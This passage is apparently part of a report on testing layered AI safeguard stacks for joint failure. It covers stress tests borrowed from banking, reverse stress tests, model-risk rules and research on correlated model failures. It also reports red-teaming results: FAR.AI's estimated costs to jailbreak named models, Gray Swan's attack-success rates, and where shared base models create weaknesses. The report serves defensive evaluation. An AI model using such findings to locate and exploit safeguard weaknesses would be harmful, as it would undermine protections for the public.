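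Grader errors create a similar limit. If a grader wrongly labels one safe answer in 1,000 as harmful, a stack that never fails will appear to fail about 0.1% of the time. Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because it estimates how often the grader would label an answer harmful. Testers need to check the apparent joint misses by hand, as well as a sample of the apparent catches for failures the grader overlooked.

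| Method | Assumption about unseen inputs | Effect of label errors | Against an adaptive attacker | Use on safeguard stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on known misses | Future misses resemble the collected ones | Harmless prompts pile up among the joint misses | Fails if the attacker finds new kinds of misses | Alotaibi and Ahmed tested all their safeguards on prompts found by attacking each one |
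| Threshold extrapolation | The trend continues to the deployed thresholds | Harmless prompts with low scores can look like tail dependence | Fails if the attack changes the scores | No known use |
| Forecasting from the highest scores | Deployment prompts come from the same source as test prompts | Grading errors can create false high scores | Untested | No known use; Jones and colleagues tested single models |
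| Importance sampling and splitting | Testers know how common inputs are and can reach every type of failure | One error on a common input can carry a large weight | Estimates the rate for a stated population, not for the attacker's choice | No known use; tests covered single models |
| Latent classes and factor models | New prompts fit the same classes or scale | Harmless prompts can look like a class that defeats every layer | Can allow for a new mix of known classes, but not for a new class | Alotaibi and Ahmed used a factor model to explain overlap |
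| Shrinkage | The default is reasonable where data are scarce | Errors matter most when there are few real joint misses | Fails if the attack makes the default too low | No known use; Kasa and colleagues tested it on model selection |

Testing on known misses is the easiest method to update when a new attack appears. Testers can run the attack against one layer and send the successful prompts to the others, though this does not replace attacking all the layers together.

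## How can stress tests and model-risk rules be applied to safeguards?

Developers can stress-test a safeguard stack by breaking or changing one part of it and counting how many harmful prompts then get past every layer. Banks run a similar test when they estimate how much they would lose in a deep recession. Regulators around the world came to rely on stress tests after the 2007–08 financial crisis, as Frame, Gerardi and Willen note in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015).

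Finance also uses three related tools. In a reverse stress test, a bank starts from a ruinous loss and works out what could cause it. A concentration limit caps how much a bank can lose if one borrower fails. Model-risk guidance covers how banks should check the statistical models they depend on. Stress tests and concentration limits don't require an estimate of how likely joint failure is, which makes them useful for safeguards that rarely fail together.

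### A stress test of three guards

Suppose three guards each read every prompt sent to a company's chatbot. Guards A and B share a base model, while guard C comes from another supplier and uses a different base model. The company tests all three on 10,000 harmful prompts. A and B each miss 500, including 200 that both miss. C misses 800, and 60 prompts get past all three.

The company then tries four scenarios, with these invented results:

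| Scenario | How the company tests it | A misses | B misses | C misses | All three miss, before | All three miss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness in the shared base model | Count every prompt as a miss for A and B | 10,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 60 | 800 |
| Unfamiliar language | Translate the prompts into Javanese | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 60 | 300 |
| Changed threshold | Make A less strict, to reduce false refusals | 1,000 | 500 | 800 | 60 | 75 |
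| Silent model update | Repeat the test after C's supplier changes its model | 500 | 500 | 700 | 60 | 110 |

The base-model scenario needs no new tests, because the company already knows which prompts C misses. This scenario is a worst case, since a real weakness might affect only some prompts. For the language scenario, a fluent speaker should check that the translated prompts are still harmful, since harmless ones would inflate the count of joint misses. To test an unfamiliar domain, the company would have to write new prompts.

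Doubling A's misses adds only 15 joint misses because B or C catches the other 485 prompts that A now lets through. The silent update to C is more harmful, even though C now misses fewer prompts overall. Of the 200 prompts that both A and B miss, C used to catch 140 but now catches only 90, so joint misses rise from 60 to 110. A company that monitored each guard separately would record the update as an improvement.

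If the guards' verdicts vary from run to run, the company should also repeat the same test to see how much the count changes by chance. It should run harmless prompts through each scenario too, to check whether the looser threshold reduced false refusals.

### Working backwards from a failure

A reverse stress test of the same stack could have four steps:

1. Define the failure. Here, the company decides that more than 1% of harmful prompts getting past all three guards is unacceptable.
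2. List everything that two or more guards share, such as a base model, training data, a written policy or a hosting provider.
3. Disable each shared item, then each pair of items, and recount the joint misses.
4. For each case that crosses the line, work out how large the fault would have to be and how the company would notice it.

Suppose a weakness in the base model makes A and B miss a share s of harmful prompts. If C still misses 8% of those, and the usual 0.6% of other prompts get past all three guards, then

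joint miss rate = 0.6% × (1 − s) + 8% × s

This reaches 1% when s is about 5.4%, so the weakness would cause an unacceptable failure even if it affected only about one harmful prompt in 18. An attacker who knew about it could use it in every prompt and succeed 8% of the time.

The company can also start from the 60 prompts that defeat all three guards. If many of them share a feature, such as an unusual format, testers can write more prompts with that feature and see how often they succeed.

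Concentration limits address the same problem with a fixed rule. International banking standards generally cap a bank's exposure to one borrower, or one group of connected borrowers, at a quarter of its core capital. A company could similarly limit its safeguard stack's joint miss rate when any one component fails. If the limit is 2%, the stack meets it when C fails, because 200 of the 10,000 prompts get past both A and B, but not when the shared base model fails, because 800 prompts get past C. Replacing B with a guard that has a third base model would help, but the stack would meet the limit only if, for every pair of guards, no more than 2% of the prompts got past both.

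### Borrowing the rules for bank models

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the best-known US guidance on model risk, a 2011 letter called SR 11-7, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The current text is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

The regulators kept two ideas from 2011 that suit safeguards well. Banks should assess the combined risk of all their models, including the risk that several will fail at once because they share assumptions, data or methods. They should also subject models to "effective challenge", which is criticism from independent experts with enough standing to force a change. The modellers MacKenzie and Spears interviewed before the crisis had the expertise to criticize the Gaussian copula, but their banks' accounting and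 bonuses depended on it.

| What the regulators recommend for bank models | What a developer could do for a safeguard stack |
|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of models | Record each layer's version, base model, training data, policy and threshold |
| Validate a model before first use | Attack the assembled stack before launch |
| Arrange effective challenge | Let people who did not build the layers choose scenarios, check labels and delay a launch |
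| Monitor performance | Repeat the joint test on a schedule and after every change |
| Validate products from suppliers | Test a purchased guard together with the other layers, even if its supplier keeps the design secret |
| Assess combined risk | Report joint misses for the whole stack and with each shared component disabled |

If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the regulators suggest restricting its use. A developer in the same position could launch to a small group of customers while the joint tests continue.

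The guidance isn't enforceable, even against banks, and it excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple rule-based software. At a bank, it would therefore not cover a chatbot, a language-model judge or a pattern-matching filter, though it might cover a conventional classifier. The OCC says the regulators plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and agents, which it calls "super intelligence". The framework covers testing, suppliers and independent challenge, but it does not require banks to add up their AI risks, the part of the model-risk guidance most relevant to joint failure. It also sets no new expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

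### When every model gets the same bad input

Conflicting instructions may also be worth testing. In August 2026, the independent author Nicholas Zinner reported in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* that severely conflicting instructions made joint failure among language models 4.3 times as common (interval 3.4 to 5.9).

The largest of the study's five stages used existing results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. Pairs of models failed together much more often than chance would predict, with a median agreement score of 0.498, where zero is chance level. After Zinner adjusted for question difficulty, the median correlation between their failures was −0.018. Shared difficulty could therefore explain most of the overlap, although only about 4% of the possible pairs had enough questions in common to compare.

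The 4.3-fold increase comes from a separate stage that used adversarial inputs. Zinner presents it as evidence that conflicting instructions can make models fail together, not as an estimate of how often this happens in practice. Milder tests had much less effect. When Zinner gave six current models the same wrong evidence, the results were consistent with no change in how often they failed together.

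A ratio like this is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because joint failure could have risen from 1% to 4.3% or from 10% to 43%. Joint failure can also rise without any change in dependence. If three independent models each failed 16.3% of the time instead of 10%, all three would fail together 4.3 times as often. The study tested general tasks instead of safeguards, so it gives developers a reason to try conflicting instructions on their own stacks, but not a reason to multiply their joint miss rates by 4.3.

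Zinner's follow-up, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026), isolated the effect of a shared input more carefully. Eight deployed models had to find and correct errors that Zinner had inserted into 1,677 tasks. In one condition, all eight received the same version of the error, while in the other, each received a version drawn at random from the same pool.

| Result | Separately drawn errors | Same error for all |
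|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate of the models | 59.23% | 59.91% |
| Tasks on which at least four of the eight failed | 69.65% | 68.99% |
| Tasks on which all eight failed | 4.59% (77 tasks) | 6.98% (117 tasks) |

The average hardly changed, but the number of tasks that every model failed rose by half, which the average alone would not have shown. The result is tentative because the study did not meet its own standard for confirmation. Zinner weighted the tasks differently from the plan and skipped a required check, which the study would have failed. The scoring was also strict, since a model that gave the right final answer still failed if it did not return the correction in the required form.

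### What would it cost to defeat the whole stack?

Outside testers usually can't switch off a company's safeguards one at a time, but they can attack the complete system. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the nonprofit FAR.AI did this with four leading models in July 2026 and estimated the cost of defeating each one. FAR.AI looked for reusable attacks that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking.

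FAR.AI found attacks on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field it tested for an estimated $58, or $24 for hacking alone. Doing the same for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such attack on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000.

The test combined publicly known techniques and some of FAR.AI's own into about 1,500 attacks. It excluded attackers who adjust their prompts after each refusal, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. A determined attacker might therefore pay much less. Expert guidance increased the number of successful attacks on some models about tenfold.

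Cost to defeat describes the joint failure of all the layers, but it isn't a joint miss rate. A system could block almost every harmful prompt and still be cheap to defeat if the few successful attacks are easy to find. The cost also doesn't show which layers failed or whether they share a weakness. Developers could find out by measuring the cost before and after disabling a component. If disabling one base model cut the cost from $14,000 to $300, the stack would depend heavily on that model.

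FAR.AI also proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand. The list includes only attacks for which at least one developer already uses a defence. FAR.AI does not consider a model secure just because it meets the standard, but a model that falls short lacks protection that competitors already have. Governments could require suppliers to meet the standard.

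### What developers publish

The developer figures and statements cited in earlier sections do not include a joint miss rate for named layers. FAR.AI complains that developers describe safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with its predecessor.

Outside tests of complete systems come closer. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons will succeed. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These are in effect joint miss rates for whatever safeguards the testers faced, on Gray Swan's private set of attacks, but they don't show how much each layer contributed. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces another safety index, partly addresses this gap by distinguishing refusals by the model from those by the service around it.

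To run the calculations in the three-guard example, outsiders would need a table showing how many prompts each combination of layers missed. Developers could publish this table without revealing the prompts.

State laws impose more general duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. None of these laws requires developers to publish joint miss rates, although an auditor could ask to see them.

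### One guard in many products

A shared guard or base model can also cause failures across companies. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes two ways this could happen, identified by researchers from Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen. Many companies may depend on the same supplier, perhaps without knowing it (concentration risk), or different systems may make similar mistakes because they have similar training data or reasoning (correlation risk). The researchers interviewed 50 experts, 36 of them Zurich executives, and did not measure how often such failures occur.

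Adding more copies of a model does little to fix a flaw they all share, a problem the Gradient Institute calls "monoculture collapse". In one experiment in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), copies of a language model watched a teammate in the card game Hanabi and had to work out which convention the teammate was following. When the teammate had received no hint, most copies chose the first option listed. Using different models reduced this kind of overlap, but not the overlap caused by some teammates being harder to read than others.

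Suppose 100 products each have a 2% chance per year that someone finds a way past their guard. An average of two products will be vulnerable each year, whether or not they share a guard. If the guards are separate and fail independently, the number will usually be close to two and almost never reach ten. If all 100 products use the same guard, all of them will be vulnerable in 2% of years and none in the rest.

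Which arrangement is safer depends on the harm. If criminals can defraud the customers of every vulnerable product, a shared guard makes a catastrophe possible. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one vulnerable product. With separate guards, at least one product would be vulnerable in about 87% of years, compared with 2% for a shared guard. FAR.AI similarly argues that security depends on the weakest leading models an attacker can reach.

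Insurers already have a method for tracing shared dependencies. In 2018 the insurance market Lloyd's commissioned a study of what a major cloud outage would cost. Zinner (2026) reports in *How Fast Can an Agent-Run Company Grow?* that the study's modellers traced which insured businesses used which cloud providers instead of relying on the providers' market shares. An insurer or regulator could do the same for guards and base models. Product names would not be enough, since two suppliers may sell different guards built from the same model.

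### The tests that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

A stress test covers only the scenarios that someone thought to include, so passing one can create false confidence. This happened with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored US mortgage companies. Their regulator used a stress test to decide how much capital they needed to survive a severe fall in the housing market. Both companies passed, but in September 2008 the government had to take control of them.

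Frame and colleagues studied a key part of the test, its treatment of 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, and found two main faults. The regulator never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, and the fall in house prices in the test scenario was not severe enough. A developer could make either mistake with safeguards, by using the same prompts for years or by choosing a language that is common in the training data to test how safeguards handle an unfamiliar one.

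These faults are reasons to run better stress tests. Developers can add each new attack to their scenarios and rerun the tests whenever a model changes. They can also avoid guessing how badly a component will fail by assuming that it fails completely, as in the base-model scenario. In the three-guard example, this assumption showed that the stack depended on one base model, without anyone having to imagine the attack that would exploit it.

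Reverse stress tests reduce reliance on imagination but can't eliminate it. If the company doesn't know that A and C learned from the same mislabelled data, it won't think to disable both. Outsiders who attack the complete stack may expose a connection missing from the company's list.

Developers can also tune their safeguards to pass a fixed public test, much as banks designed securities to suit the rating agencies' software. FAR.AI therefore withheld some of its attacks, and Gray Swan keeps its test questions private.
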